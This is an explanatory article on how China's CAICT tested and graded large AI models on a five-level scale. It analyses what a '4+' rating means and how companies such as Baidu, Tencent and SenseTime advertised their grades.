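# CAICT's five-level grading of Chinese large models and the "4+" ratings

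## CAICT and its standards for large models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). From 2023 it tested Chinese large models (big pre-trained AI systems that handle text, images, speech or a combination of these) against written standards and graded the results on a five-level scale. Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime and other companies then advertised a grade of "4+" as the highest awarded or the highest possible. The grade was neither an official ranking nor a government permit, though it is easy to mistake for either because a state institute awarded it against a "standard".

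Buyers had reason to want a way to sort models. By July 2025, Chinese developers had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025).

### The institute, the alliance and the label

The English translation of CAICT's *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)* introduces the institute as a state-affiliated think tank under MIIT. Its formal status is "public institution" (事业单位). A translator's note to MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) says that government departments create, lead and usually fund such institutions, but that the institutions do not count as government agencies and their staff are not civil servants. CAICT therefore answers to the ministry responsible for the AI industry, and it does not license AI products. Much of its work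 is research and gathering statistics. For example, it was the source of China Daily's figure of more than 5,100 AI companies in China.

CAICT often works with companies through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), so a document with AIIA's name on the cover may be largely CAICT's work. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, describes how CAICT used the alliance to draft and publish a set of safety commitments in December 2024. Twenty-two companies had signed them by the time of the report, and 18 published accounts of their safety practice under the commitments in July 2025. The alliance also runs AI Safety Benchmark, a series of tests on content safety, data security and ethics.

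CAICT calls its family of AI standards and assessments "Trusted AI" (可信AI). It published a white paper on trustworthy AI in 2021. *人工智能白皮书* (2022), its general white paper on AI, followed in April 2022 and named trustworthiness as one of three directions for the field, alongside technical innovation and engineering. The paper called for applying abstract governance principles throughout the life cycle of an AI system, and a standard with checkable clauses is one way to do that.

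The Trusted AI label covers more than the word "trusted" suggests. SenseTime's *A First in China*, a company announcement, describes a Trusted AI evaluation of multimodal models, which combine several kinds of data such as text and images. CAICT's Institute of Artificial Intelligence launched the evaluation in January 2025 and tested against a separate standard, "Technical Requirements and Evaluation Methods for Multimodal Foundation Models". Two Trusted AI grades can therefore come from different tests based on different standards, and a reader who sees only "4+" cannot tell which standard applies.

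### Group standards

China's Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, recognizes national, industry, local, group and enterprise standards. Associations, chambers of commerce, federations and industrial technology alliances write group standards together with companies in their field. Members adopt these standards by agreement, outsiders may use them voluntarily, and no ministry has to approve the text.

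The standards also come from a wide range of issuers. SCBDIF, an industry federation in Sichuan, issued *AI 大模型应用能力成熟度评价标准* (2024) to grade the maturity of large-model applications. Its drafters argue that large models have no common system of evaluation, and that companies need a scientific basis for choosing a model to avoid following the crowd or wasting money. The Internet Society of China's *人工智能 大规模预训练模型总体技术要求及评估方法* (2025) followed in March 2025 and sets out general technical requirements and evaluation methods for large models. CAICT helped draft it, along with China Mobile, Baidu, Huawei and 18 other bodies. Both documents are meant to provide a unified or standard way to evaluate large models, but developers do not have to follow either.

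Group standard numbers normally include a T and the issuer's initials, as in T/SCBDIF 001-2024 and T/ISC 0076-2025. AIIA's documents begin with AIIA/PG and have no T, which suggests that the alliance issued them outside the national numbering scheme. In practice they work like group standards, in that an alliance issues the text and companies decide whether to apply for a test against it.

National standards rank above CAICT's standards for large models. In July 2023, *Large scale model testing standard set for China* (Wang, 2023) reported that work had begun on a national standard for testing large models, with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, 360 and Huawei Cloud among the six joint leaders. The national standard on metrics and methods, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), came out on 28 February 2025. Its GB/T prefix marks it as recommended, so it too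 is voluntary. By then, MIIT and three other central bodies had set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026, with evaluation methods for large models among the subjects. Group standards do not count towards that target.

### Checking clauses and ranking models

What CAICT ran were conformity tests. The tester goes through a standard requirement by requirement and asks whether the product meets each one. The Internet Society of China standard is a convenient place to see what such requirements look like:

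- A large-model system "shall" handle interruptions in training, for instance by saving its state and resuming from there.
- It "shall" support at least one method of distributed training, that is, of splitting the work across many chips.
- Support for diagnosing errors found in testing is only a "should".
- Much of the part on safety consists of items with the answer "supported" or "not supported": whether the model copes with misspelt text or noisy audio, whether the developer records model versions, whether the model displays its reasoning.

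A system with one method of distributed training satisfies the second item as well as a system with four. The test shows whether a system meets the minimum requirement, but not how far it exceeds it, unless the tester adds a scale, as CAICT did with its levels.

A ranked benchmark gives every model the same questions and orders the models by score. *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (Jiang, Li and Miao, 2024), a University of Hong Kong study, ranked 14 models on Chinese-language tasks. It queried them through their programming interfaces and combined human ratings of language ability and safety with accuracy on tests of specialist subjects in a weighted score. The ranking shows which models did better on those questions in January 2024. A conformity result shows that a model met the listed requirements, but not how it compares with a rival, which may have met them more comfortably or never applied.

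The two overlap a little in practice, because the Internet Society's standard also contains a scoring procedure. The evaluator chooses capabilities, metrics and datasets, then combines the results, for example by weighted average. Two laboratories can therefore both follow the standard and produce scores that aren't meaningfully comparable.

CAICT made the same complaint about safety testing in January 2026, saying that the industry had not agreed on methods, datasets or metrics and that results from different institutions were hard to compare. Six months later, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had started to build their own safety benchmark.

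### The series and its dates

The standards behind the original ratings form a series titled 大规模预训练模型技术和应用评估方法, "Technical and application assessment methods for large-scale pre-trained models". Part 4, on trustworthiness, is numbered AIIA/PG 0074-2022. The Internet Society of China standard requires the infrastructure, data, models and services of a large-model system to comply with sections 6 to 9 of Part 4. This gives Part 4 a use outside CAICT's own assessments, but it is weak evidence of outside approval because CAICT contributed to both documents.

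The document has a 2022 number, so the project was under way before the rush of Chinese models in 2023. Baidu, SenseTime, iFlytek, Alibaba and others brought out their own models that year, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The title also fits the earlier period, since it refers to "large-scale pre-trained models" and does not mention chat or generated content.

It is unclear how much of the series existed by then. *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), a joint report on trustworthy large models, was published that December by CAICT's cloud computing and big data institute and SenseTime, one of the companies CAICT rated. It says CAICT "has started" (已经启动) to develop the series, which is to cover the development, deployment and application of large models. The report also calls Part 4 the first Chinese standard on the trustworthiness of large models, but this claim comes from the institute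 behind the standard and a company with an interest in it.

The simplest way to reconcile "has started" in late 2023 with a 2022 number is that Part 4, or a first version of it, came early while work on other parts continued. This is an inference, since the joint report's passage on standards gives no titles or dates for the other parts, and the Internet Society's standard lists only Part 4 among its references. The firm date for Part 4 therefore can't be assumed to apply to the whole series.

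The Internet Society's standard also draws on AIIA/PG 0141-2024, which sets requirements for AI development platforms that handle large models. If AIIA numbers its documents in order, it issued 66 documents in the roughly two years between Part 4 and that one.

CAICT began testing companies' models against the series in 2023. The month of the first test is harder to establish, because SenseTime and CAICT do not give it in their account of the standards, and the dates in circulation come mostly from the rated companies' announcements. SenseTime and CAICT wrote at the end of 2023 that standards for evaluating large models were still rather scarce, and that the field lacked scientific and effective testing tools and methods, which made it hard to judge the quality of what models generate. This was probably an accurate description of the field at the time, though an awkward one for a tester and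 a tested company to publish.

### Filing, and the other institute's assessment

Chinese law does require filing (备案), which means registering with the internet regulator. On 10 July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China issued interim measures for generative AI services, which SenseTime and CAICT describe as the country's first rules aimed at large models. A company must complete a security assessment and file before it offers such a service to the public.

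*Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), a notice from the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, describes the filing process for Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant. The city recommends the assistant for filing, and several national authorities, including the cyberspace office, review it before it counts as approved for operation. By 11 November 2025, 163 models in Beijing alone had passed filing. The assistant relies on Skylark, a model from Douyin, but Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company had its own filing. In this case, at least, filing was tied to the public-facing service rather than to the supplier of the underlying technology.

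The technical standard for public generative AI services is also separate from CAICT's series. China's committee for information security standards prepared it as a national standard on basic safety requirements, and SenseTime and CAICT present that work as support for regulation. According to the translator's introduction to the English version, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese developers compete and how quickly they replace their models.

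A 4+ grade does not satisfy the filing requirement, so a company that holds one may still have no right to open its model to the public. A company can also file and launch its model without any CAICT evaluation.

People also confuse CAICT's grades with an assessment by a sister institute, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). In December 2023, models from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and 360 passed CESI's "large model standard compliance assessment". Like CAICT, CESI is a think tank under MIIT, and a translation of its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) gives its other name as the ministry's Fourth Electronics Research Institute. The assessment covered generalization, intelligence and safety across text, speech and images, and one aim was to create a directory of compliant models. Yicai Global's *The healthy and orderly development of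 the artificial intelligence industry* (2023), a market note of 26 December, called it the "national test".

In foreign coverage, the headline of The Decoder's *China releases first four politically approved language models* went further and presented the assessment as political clearance. The article also discusses the Communist Party's demand that generative AI reflect socialist values. That demand is real, but the article lists general ability and safety as the criteria for CESI's test. By the article's own dates, Baidu's ERNIE Bot, which had about 100 million users, had been open since August, so an assessment in December could not have been its permission to operate.

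CAICT and CESI are easy to confuse because both are under the same ministry, both tested large models against "standards" in 2023, and Baidu and Tencent took part in both exercises. CAICT assigned levels, while The Decoder reports CESI's result as a simple pass. The "national test" did not use a finished national standard, since the one on metrics and methods for large models appeared fourteen months later.

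## What was tested and what a grade meant

A CAICT grade applied to one part of the standard, so a model could have a top grade for one part and a lower grade, or none, for another. For example, *What Is Tencent's Hunyuan LLM and How Is It Shaping AI Applications?*, Tencent Cloud Developer's condensed version of a company post from September 2023, reports that Tencent's Hunyuan model took a conformity test of 66 capability items and achieved the highest scores in "model development" and "model capability". The post mentions no other parts and gives no overall result.

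### The parts of the standard

The series covers at least four subjects: model development, model capability, model application and trustworthiness. The full texts are hard to obtain, so any description of the parts has to rely on their titles, on what CAICT and the companies wrote about them, and on similar public standards.

The model development part covers the tools and processes a company uses to prepare data and to train, fine-tune (train further for particular tasks) and test a model. A good result here does not mean that the finished model answers questions well. CAICT has since led work on more official standards for part of this subject. In August 2026 MIIT approved a set of CAICT-led industry standards for large-model platforms, according to Yicai's *中国信通院牵头的大模型平台系列行业标准发布* (2026). They cover data processing, training, inference (running a trained model) and managing computing resources,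 and four of them were due to take effect on 1 November.

The model capability part tests what a model can do, such as summarizing a text. The Internet Society of China's standard groups such tasks under understanding, generation and reasoning. CAICT helped draft that standard, so its own grouping may be similar.

Less is known about model application. SenseTime and CAICT list it as a subject of the series, along with development and deployment, but do not describe the items tested. Trustworthiness is Part 4 and Tencent names two other parts, so application is probably Part 3, and deployment may belong to one of the others. The best guide to what the application part covered is a later CAICT assessment of multimodal models. SenseTime reported results from it for "practical applications", where the criteria were coverage of industries, adaptability to different settings, variety of applications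 and ease of use.

Part 4 is on trustworthiness, and the foreword to the report by SenseTime and CAICT lists the risks the term is meant to cover: security holes, leaks of private data, vulnerability to attack, bias and discrimination, and infringement and misuse. It is less clear whether Part 4 covers harmful or false output. The Internet Society's standard lists infrastructure, data, models, services and content as five areas of system safety, but it cites Part 4 for only the first four and sets no requirement of its own for content in that clause. Either Part 4 has no section on content or the drafters chose not to cite it.

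How the 66 items divide between these parts is unclear. They may all belong to the two parts that Tencent names, which is the more natural reading, or they may cover the whole series, with Tencent reporting only its best results. Either way, the post gives no result for trustworthiness, so Hunyuan's "highest scores" are not a finding about safety.

CAICT also ran a test in 2023 that seems to have produced a pass but no level. TechNode's *Qihoo 360's new AI product becomes first in China to pass industry appraisal* (2023) reports that on 12 June a model from Qihoo 360, a security software company, became the first Chinese model to pass an evaluation of "trustworthy AIGC large language model basic capabilities" (AIGC stands for AI-generated content). The test has a different name from the graded series, and it is unclear whether the two shared any items. TechNode adds that CAICT's working group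 on large language models had vice chairs from iFlytek, Huawei and Baidu, which all made large models themselves.

### The five levels and the meaning of 4+

The five levels are the least documented part of the scheme. In their accounts, the companies give a grade and call it the highest, but do not explain how a level 3 model differs from a level 2 model. No known CAICT text defines the levels, though the standard itself or the reports that CAICT gives to companies may do so. For now, one can say only that a higher level means a better result on the items in that assessment.

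SenseTime calls 4+ the "highest possible rating" in its announcement about multimodal models, though a reader would expect a five-level scale to have a 5 above it.

If SenseTime is right, 4+ is the highest possible grade. The five levels could then be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4+, which would be an odd numbering but would fit both the scale and the announcement. SenseTime's phrase is the most direct evidence for this reading, but the company has an interest in the answer, and the English could be a loose translation of a Chinese phrase such as "highest at present".

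The other possibility is that 4+ means "above 4 but short of 5", and that it was the best result so far when the companies announced it. The main evidence comes from Baidu. CAICT gave its X1 Turbo model an overall 4+ in a separate assessment of reasoning with 24 items. Baidu Tech Salon's *Baidu AI Day 2024*, also a condensed version of a company post, breaks the result down: 16 items scored 5, seven scored 4 and one scored 3. (The year in the headline is wrong. Huanqiu's *百度CTO王海峰:飞桨文心开发者已达2185万* reports the launch of X1 Turbo on 25 April 2025, so the Baidu event on 20 May was in 2025 too.)

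These figures allow some simple arithmetic. The unweighted mean is

(16 × 5 + 7 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 24 = 111 / 24 ≈ 4.6

A mean of 4.6 fits the label "4+", and individual items could clearly score 5. CAICT did not use the lowest item score as the overall grade, since that would have given X1 Turbo a 3. It also did not round the mean to the nearest whole level, which would have given X1 Turbo a 5, unless 5 was unavailable as an overall grade.

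The breakdown still doesn't settle whether 4+ is the top overall grade. CAICT could score items from 1 to 5 but use a different scale for the overall grade, with 4+ as its top band, so even a model with 5 on all 24 items would receive 4+. The reasoning assessment also dates from 2025, and the 2023 tests may have followed other rules. Tencent's claim of the "highest scores" could refer to the top of the scale or to the best result among the models tested.

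The second reading seems somewhat more likely, since it explains the plus sign and the item scores without assuming a second scale. But SenseTime's statement contradicts it, and the question will remain unresolved until CAICT publishes the rule or awards a 5.

On both readings, "4+" probably covers a wide range of results. If it means any unweighted mean above 4 and below 5, a model with one 5 and twenty-three 4s (a mean of 4.04) would get the same "4+" as a model with twenty-three 5s and one 4 (4.96). CAICT may have set a higher bar, such as 4.5, or given some items more weight than others. The accounts from Tencent, Baidu and SenseTime include no thresholds or weights, and no CAICT document that gives them has been found.

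### Two kinds of clause

The Internet Society of China's standard T/ISC 0076-2025 shows more clearly how such items work, because its full text is public. It was not the basis for the 2023 grades, and it has no five-level grade.

The first kind is the support clause, often in the form "shall support at least one". The bar can be very low:

- The system must run on at least two types of computing chip, such as a CPU and a GPU. An ordinary AI server contains both.
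- It must support at least one storage medium, for instance a solid-state drive or a hard disk.
- It must support at least one deep learning framework (the software in which developers write and train models), such as PyTorch or Baidu's PaddlePaddle.
- It must support at least one way of compressing a model and one technique for speeding up inference.

Any company that has trained and launched a large model would almost automatically meet most of these requirements. The wording is also sometimes careless. The standard requires the system to support at least one method of fine-tuning, but defines fine-tuning as "the entire ecosystem" built around a large model, with subsystems for infrastructure, data, models and applications. The drafters evidently copied the definition of "large-model system" into the wrong entry. An experienced tester will understand the requirement, but only by already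 knowing what fine-tuning is.

The second kind of clause names a task and a way to measure performance on it. For text classification, answering questions and mathematical reasoning, the measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. For translation, one measure is BLEU, which compares the model's translation with a reference translation:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the model's translation that also occur in the reference, and wₙ is the weight given to sequences of that length. BP is a penalty for translations that are too short. The score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Single-word matches mostly reflect correct vocabulary, while longer matches reflect fluency.

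Some qualities need human raters, who score each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, usefulness and coherence. The evaluator then averages the scores. This scale is separate from CAICT's five levels. An overall 3 means that most of the answer is wrong or untrue, and a 3 for completeness means that 60% of the information is missing. A 4 allows for errors that do not affect the main point.

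The standard sets no pass mark for the measured tasks. Instead, an appendix shows how to turn results into a score, using a telecoms model for customer service. The model identified the customer's intention correctly in 1,150 of 1,352 cases, or 85%, and scored 93% on sorting enquiries by type of business. The evaluator gives these tasks weights of 0.6 and 0.4, based on business needs and expert experience:

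85 × 0.6 + 93 × 0.4 = 88.2

With the weights reversed, the same model would score 89.8. The difference is small here because the model does about equally well on both tasks. It can be much larger for a model with uneven abilities.

### How two unequal models can get the same grade

The following figures are invented, and so are the two models. Both models meet four support clauses, and both take two measured tests.

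| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Resumes interrupted training | Yes | Yes |
| Methods of distributed training (one needed) | 4 | 1 |
| Methods of fine-tuning (one needed) | 3 | 1 |
| Methods of compression (one needed) | 3 | 1 |
| Text classification, accuracy | 84% | 92% |
| Mathematical reasoning, accuracy | 81% | 52% |

Both models score four out of four on the support clauses, even though Model A's developer has far more tools. On the measured tasks, Model B is better at sorting texts but gets almost half of the mathematics problems wrong.

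The overall ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights, Model A scores 82.5 and Model B scores 72. With weights of 0.8 for classification and 0.2 for mathematics, Model B leads slightly, 84 to 83.4. A buyer who wants help with invoices would need to know which weights the evaluator had used.

Suppose a tester scores all six items from 1 to 5. Each support clause a model meets earns a 5. Accuracy of 90% or more also earns a 5, and the score drops by one point for each ten-point band below that, to a minimum of 1. Model A gets 4 on both measured tasks, for a mean of 4, and Model B gets 5 and 1, for a mean of 3. Including the four support clauses raises the means to 4.67 and 4.33. If 4+ meant any score between 4 and 5, both models would receive it.

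It is unknown whether CAICT combined items in this way. It kept development and capability separate, which would limit the effect if most support clauses belonged to development. But the same effect can occur within a single part when easy items outnumber hard ones, and with 66 items, the 2023 test could easily have had that imbalance.

### The multimodal assessment of 2025

More than 60 organizations developed the standard for CAICT's multimodal assessment, according to SenseTime. The assessment has four modules: core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialized testing. These cover two "core competency domains" and more than 30 capability indicators.

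The announcement does not name the two domains, but they are probably the two headings under which it presents SenseTime's results. The first, core technical ability, covers combining different kinds of data, converting one kind into another, and perceiving, understanding and generating content across them. The second, practical application, covers the criteria on industries and ease of use mentioned earlier. A model's coverage of industries depends partly on its developer's sales and partnerships, so a grade that includes it reflects more than how well the model handles images or sound.

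Multimodal output is also harder to score automatically. The Internet Society's standard uses accuracy to score answers to questions about a picture and lists several automatic measures for generated images, but it lists only human judgement for video generated from text. Raters consider their overall impression, the video's technical and artistic quality, and whether it looks AI-generated. CAICT's method may differ, and SenseTime does not describe how much CAICT relied on human raters. SenseTime also does not give scores for the 30-odd indicators, which makes its 4+ harder to interpret than Baidu's.

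CAICT's levels are easy to confuse with the rankings from FactTesting, a separate benchmark that AIIA runs. Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal About China's Large Language Models?* reports that FactTesting began in 2024 and had covered more than 200 models in six rounds. In 2025 AIIA extended it to multimodal understanding and to image and video generation, so AIIA and CAICT, which are closely linked, were both testing multimodal models that year.

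## Which models were rated and how companies advertised it

In known announcements, only two models have a 4+ rating, Baidu's ERNIE X1 Turbo and SenseTime's SenseNova Unified Large Model. Both received it in 2025, in assessments outside the original series. In 2023, Tencent claimed "highest scores" without giving a level, and Qihoo 360 announced a pass. A fifth model, Autohome's Cangjie, holds a certificate from CTTL, a CAICT testing laboratory.

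| Model (company) | Date of announcement | What CAICT tested | Result as stated | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE X1 Turbo (Baidu) | 20 May 2025 | Reasoning, 24 items | "4+", first Chinese model to pass | Baidu Tech Salon, condensed repost |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | 7 September 2023 | Model development and model capability (66 items in the whole test) | "Highest scores" in both, no level | Tencent Cloud Developer, condensed repost |
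| SenseNova Unified Large Model (SenseTime) | 2025, April or later | Multimodal abilities, 30-odd indicators | "Level 4+", "highest possible" | SenseTime |
| 360GPT-S2-V8 (Qihoo 360) | 12 June 2023 | Basic capabilities, ten criteria | Pass, no level | TechNode, from the Chinese outlet Jiemian |
| Cangjie (Autohome) | Undated | Models for car-service platforms | Met the requirements, no level | CTTL |

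Only the Autohome result comes from CAICT itself. The website BestHub condensed the Baidu and Tencent posts and published them in English, so a phrase like "highest scores" may not match the Chinese original.

Huawei, Alibaba and iFlytek have no known CAICT grade for a model. The state telecom operators China Telecom and China Unicom have CAICT certificates, but for an appliance and a cloud platform. A missing grade is little evidence of a model's quality, because the company may never have applied, or may have received a 3 and not announced it. Companies have little reason to announce a middling grade, so we can't tell from the announcements how rare a 4+ was.

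The 360 result is the earliest and the least detailed. TechNode lists the ten criteria: creative generation, multi-turn dialogue, coding, logical reasoning, answering knowledge questions, reading comprehension, text classification, translation, rewriting, and generating images from text. It does not report a score for any of them or whether a model had to meet all ten.

### Baidu's ERNIE X1 Turbo

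Baidu's 4+ rating is for X1 Turbo, a model from 2025. There is no known announcement of a 4+ for ERNIE Bot, the company's 2023 chatbot. The Decoder's *Baidu's new Ernie models are taking on Deepseek and OpenAI* describes the launch of X1 Turbo and ERNIE 4.5 Turbo at Baidu's 2025 developer conference in Wuhan. Baidu promoted the models' low prices there and said 4.5 Turbo matched OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and beat its GPT-4o at processing text and images. The CAICT grade followed 25 days later, at a Baidu event in Beijing.

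According to the summary at the top of Baidu Tech Salon's post, CAICT awarded X1 Turbo "the highest '4+' rating across 24 capability tests". This could be misread as a 4+ on every test, but the item scores further down include one 3, for an item the post does not identify.

The grade also does not support the summary's claim of a "leading position" among Chinese models. The same post calls X1 Turbo the first Chinese model to pass the assessment, so no other Chinese model had a passing result to compare it with. Baidu had better evidence in AIIA's FactTesting benchmark, which ranks models and had put X1, X1 Turbo's predecessor, first for reasoning six weeks earlier, according to BestHub's *Release of the 'Fangsheng' Large Model Benchmark Results (Q1 2025)*.

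In its post, Baidu also says the evaluators praised structured logical reasoning, balanced efficiency, "robust data mechanisms" and better safety, but it doesn't name any evaluator or quote a report. If the list is accurate, the "reasoning" assessment covered more than problem-solving, since efficiency and data handling are qualities of the system around the model.

The grade does not cover ERNIE 4.5 Turbo, which Baidu promoted at the same event and described in more technical detail. It also does not cover the other products shown there, including a coding assistant with 7.6 million users and more than 100,000 AI presenters for live-streamed sales.

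### Tencent's Hunyuan

Tencent launched Hunyuan on 7 September 2023 at its annual summit in Shenzhen. It mentioned CAICT in its developer post but not in its English press release. Both report that the model had more than 100 billion parameters, was trained on more than two trillion tokens (word fragments), and was already connected to about 50 Tencent products.

Tencent left all test results out of its English release, so it wasn't hiding the CAICT result in particular. In that release, it promises "strong Chinese language processing abilities" and then discusses meeting minutes, advertising and the growth of its cloud business abroad. Only in the developer post does Tencent claim 30–50% fewer hallucinations (invented facts) than leading open-source models and strong results on three academic benchmarks. It may have judged that foreign journalists and investors wanted a business story.

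Tencent Cloud Developer makes the claim of "highest scores" in one sentence, without giving the scores or the number of other models tested. The wording would be consistent with a 4+ rating, but no known Tencent text gives a level. The post also names the academic benchmarks MMLU, CEval and AGI-eval and singles out Chinese science and mathematics, but gives no figures for them.

A year later, Si Xiao (2024), a Tencent vice-president and head of its research institute, reviewed the company's progress in *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践*, an article for the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Bulletin*. The article cites Hunyuan's first place among Chinese models in the August 2024 ranking of SuperCLUE-V, a multimodal benchmark, where it scored 71.95, just behind GPT-4o. It also mentions a first prize from the Chinese Institute of Electronics for Angel, Tencent's machine-learning platform, but not the CAICT test.

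Readers of that journal would have known what CAICT is, so the result was probably left out because it was old. Si describes a Hunyuan with a trillion parameters and a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each input. In September 2023 Tencent had given the model's size only as more than 100 billion parameters. The model had changed under the same name, so a score from 2023 no longer did much to advertise it.

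### SenseTime's SenseNova

SenseTime's announcement has the boldest headline of the three, "A First in China". SenseTime claims that SenseNova Unified was the first model in China to receive the top grade in CAICT's multimodal assessment. The assessment had only just completed its first round, so no model could have received the grade earlier. The claim could be true even if SenseNova had been the only entrant, and SenseTime doesn't say how many models took part or whether any rival also got a 4+.

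The announcement also applies the grade beyond the model that earned it. It first attributes the 4+ to SenseNova Unified, which SenseTime launched in January 2025. It then describes SenseNova V6, launched in April, which has longer chains of reasoning, memory and the ability to analyse ten-minute videos. By the end, it attributes the rating to "SenseNova", without naming a model, and says the rating highlights its "industry-leading reasoning capabilities".

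As written, SenseTime's announcement uses a grade for one set of abilities to advertise another. SenseTime does not say that CAICT tested V6, although V6 may be a later version of the unified model. It also does not list reasoning among the strengths it reports from the test, although CAICT may have tested reasoning under another heading.

SenseTime called the assessment one of the "leading and most influential" of its kind in China, though the test had existed for only a few months and had completed just one round.

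### Other accolades from 2023

Baidu could advertise strong assessment results in 2023 without a CAICT grade. In July the market research company IDC published an assessment of 14 Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and iFlytek. Fan (2023) reported in *Baidu going full steam ahead to aid LLMs* that Baidu's model received full marks on seven of 12 indicators and ranked first in algorithms, general capabilities, innovation and industrial coverage.

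Baidu Tech Salon's *IDC Report* says Baidu had the "sole" full score for algorithms. Baidu also received full marks on six other indicators, but at least some of those were probably shared, since Baidu would surely have mentioned being alone at the top on all of them. It fell short of full marks on the remaining five.

According to the body of the same post, 150,000 enterprises had applied for access to ERNIE Bot, which agrees with Fan's report that they had requested beta testing. The summary at the top misstates this as "extensive industry deployments with over 150,000 enterprises", so a reader who stops there will mistake the applicants for customers. BestHub may have introduced the error when it condensed the post.

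Three other tests gave Baidu further material that year:

- A test by the state-run newspaper China Science Daily put ERNIE 3.5 ahead of ChatGPT 3.5 in overall ability, and ahead of GPT-4 in Chinese. Baidu cited it in a company statement, which South China Morning Post's *Baidu says latest version Ernie Bot has surpassed ChatGPT 3.5* covered.
- Xinhua Institute, a think tank affiliated with the state news agency, placed ERNIE Bot above the chatbots of Alibaba, iFlytek and SenseTime but below both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, according to South China Morning Post's *Baidu's Ernie Bot tops Chinese large language model rankings*.
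- A team at Tsinghua University's journalism school compared seven models on 20 measures. In Baidu Tech Salon's *Tsinghua University Report Ranks Baidu Wenxin Yiyan First Among Chinese Large Language* *Models*, ERNIE Bot comes first among the Chinese models, beats ChatGPT and ties with GPT-4.

These results disagree about whether Baidu had caught up with the older OpenAI model, possibly because the tests used different questions and different versions of ERNIE. But all of them, like IDC's, compare Baidu with named competitors, so "first" has a definite meaning in each. A CAICT grade does not itself include such a comparison, yet the two kinds of result look much alike in an advertisement.

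Baidu was also helping to write the tests, as a joint leader of the work on a national standard. Wu Tian, a Baidu vice-president, spoke for the company about that work in July 2023. Wu also helped present Baidu's models at the May 2025 event where the company publicized its 4+ rating.

### What the advertising phrases are relative to

Qihoo 360 claimed to be first in June 2023, Baidu in May 2025, SenseTime around the same time and Autohome at an unknown date. All four claims can be true because they concern different assessments. Baidu's model was the first to pass its test, whereas SenseTime's was the first to get the top grade in the multimodal test, which other models could have passed earlier with a lower grade.

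The Autohome case shows how little a "first" may require. CTTL wrote the test method itself, numbered FG-Z18-0007-02, and its announcement presents Autohome's certificate as the start of the scheme, so no other company could have been earlier. Autohome still had to meet the requirements, which covered general ability, knowledge of the car trade, multimodal ability, and security and compliance. But the word "first" adds only that it was certified before anyone else, and every new test CAICT or its laboratory introduces creates another first place to advertise.

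A "highest" rating refers to a level on a scale, and in Tencent's case to levels on two parts of a standard. Any number of models can share the top level, and a model can keep it after better models reach the same level. A model with the highest overall rating can also score lower on individual items, as X1 Turbo did with a 3 on one item.

The word "only" appears more often in Baidu's publicity for IDC's reports than in the CAICT announcements. Whether the claim holds depends on which models took part and what threshold the company chooses. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *Why Baidu's Wenxin Model Dominates IDC's 2025 Large Model Evaluation*, Baidu's was the only one of 12 models with perfect scores in seven of this evaluation's eight categories. That wording would hide a rival with six. In CAICT tests, the "first to pass" is also the only model to have passed until a second does, but the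 announcement stays online unchanged after that.

"Authoritative" (权威) is the loosest of the four, because it describes the speaker's opinion of the tester. CTTL applies the word to itself. SenseTime applies it to SuperCLUE, a benchmark unconnected with its CAICT grade, in an announcement that SenseNova V6.5 had come first in China in SuperCLUE's December 2025 multimodal ranking. In August 2026 CAICT, in a notice carried by Yicai, described the new industry standards for large-model platforms as an authoritative basis for developing and choosing products. The word is better justified there, because MIIT had approved those standards. In the other two cases it mainly expresses the writer's approval of the result or the tester.

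### Certificates for cloud services and appliances

Companies advertise CAICT results for cloud products in similar language. On 30 March 2025 China Telecom's cloud business, Tianyi Cloud, announced an "authoritative certification" in *引领人工智能时代,天翼云息壤智算一体机获信通院权威认证*. The product was an appliance that combines computing hardware with preinstalled software and large models. It had passed three CAICT tests: one for lightweight large-model appliances, one for machines that companies use to both train and run models, and one for complete computing packages.

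Tianyi Cloud describes itself as part of the "first batch" (首批) of cloud providers to pass, but its announcement doesn't give the size of the batch. The phrase covers only cloud providers, so hardware makers could have passed earlier. The company concludes that it has set "a new benchmark" for the industry, based on three passes with no grades or scores.

The announcement then moves on to a version of the appliance with DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, which were in great demand at the time. It does not make clear whether CAICT tested that version. SenseTime similarly moved from SenseNova Unified to V6. In both cases, customers were more likely to be shopping for the newer product.

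In June 2026, Huawei Cloud received a certificate after CAICT assessed its service for using AI models over the internet, which providers typically charge for by the token. The result was modest, and other outlets later picked it up. The first report, *华为云通过中国信通院“可信AI-Token服务质量评估”* (2026) in the newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times), is a few lines long. Huawei's service passed, meeting the requirements in six areas: the models on offer, performance, trustworthiness, maintenance, user experience and billing. The report contains no claim to a "first" and no comparison with competitors.

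Less than four hours later, the technology site ITBear published a longer version, *华为云MaaS模型即服务通过中国信通院评估，六大维度均达指标要求*, and gave its source as "the internet". The headline still says that the service met the requirements, but the text calls Huawei's product the "first" to pass in every area and says every indicator reached an "industry-leading level". ITBear adds that the service generates tokens 17% more accurately than the industry average and is stable more than 99.99% of the time, and attributes these figures to unnamed technical documents.

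Some of the additions could be true, but the earlier report supports only the claim that a requirement was met, which is different from leading an industry. There is no sign that Huawei or CAICT asked for the stronger wording, so a buyer who finds an inflated claim can't assume the company made it.

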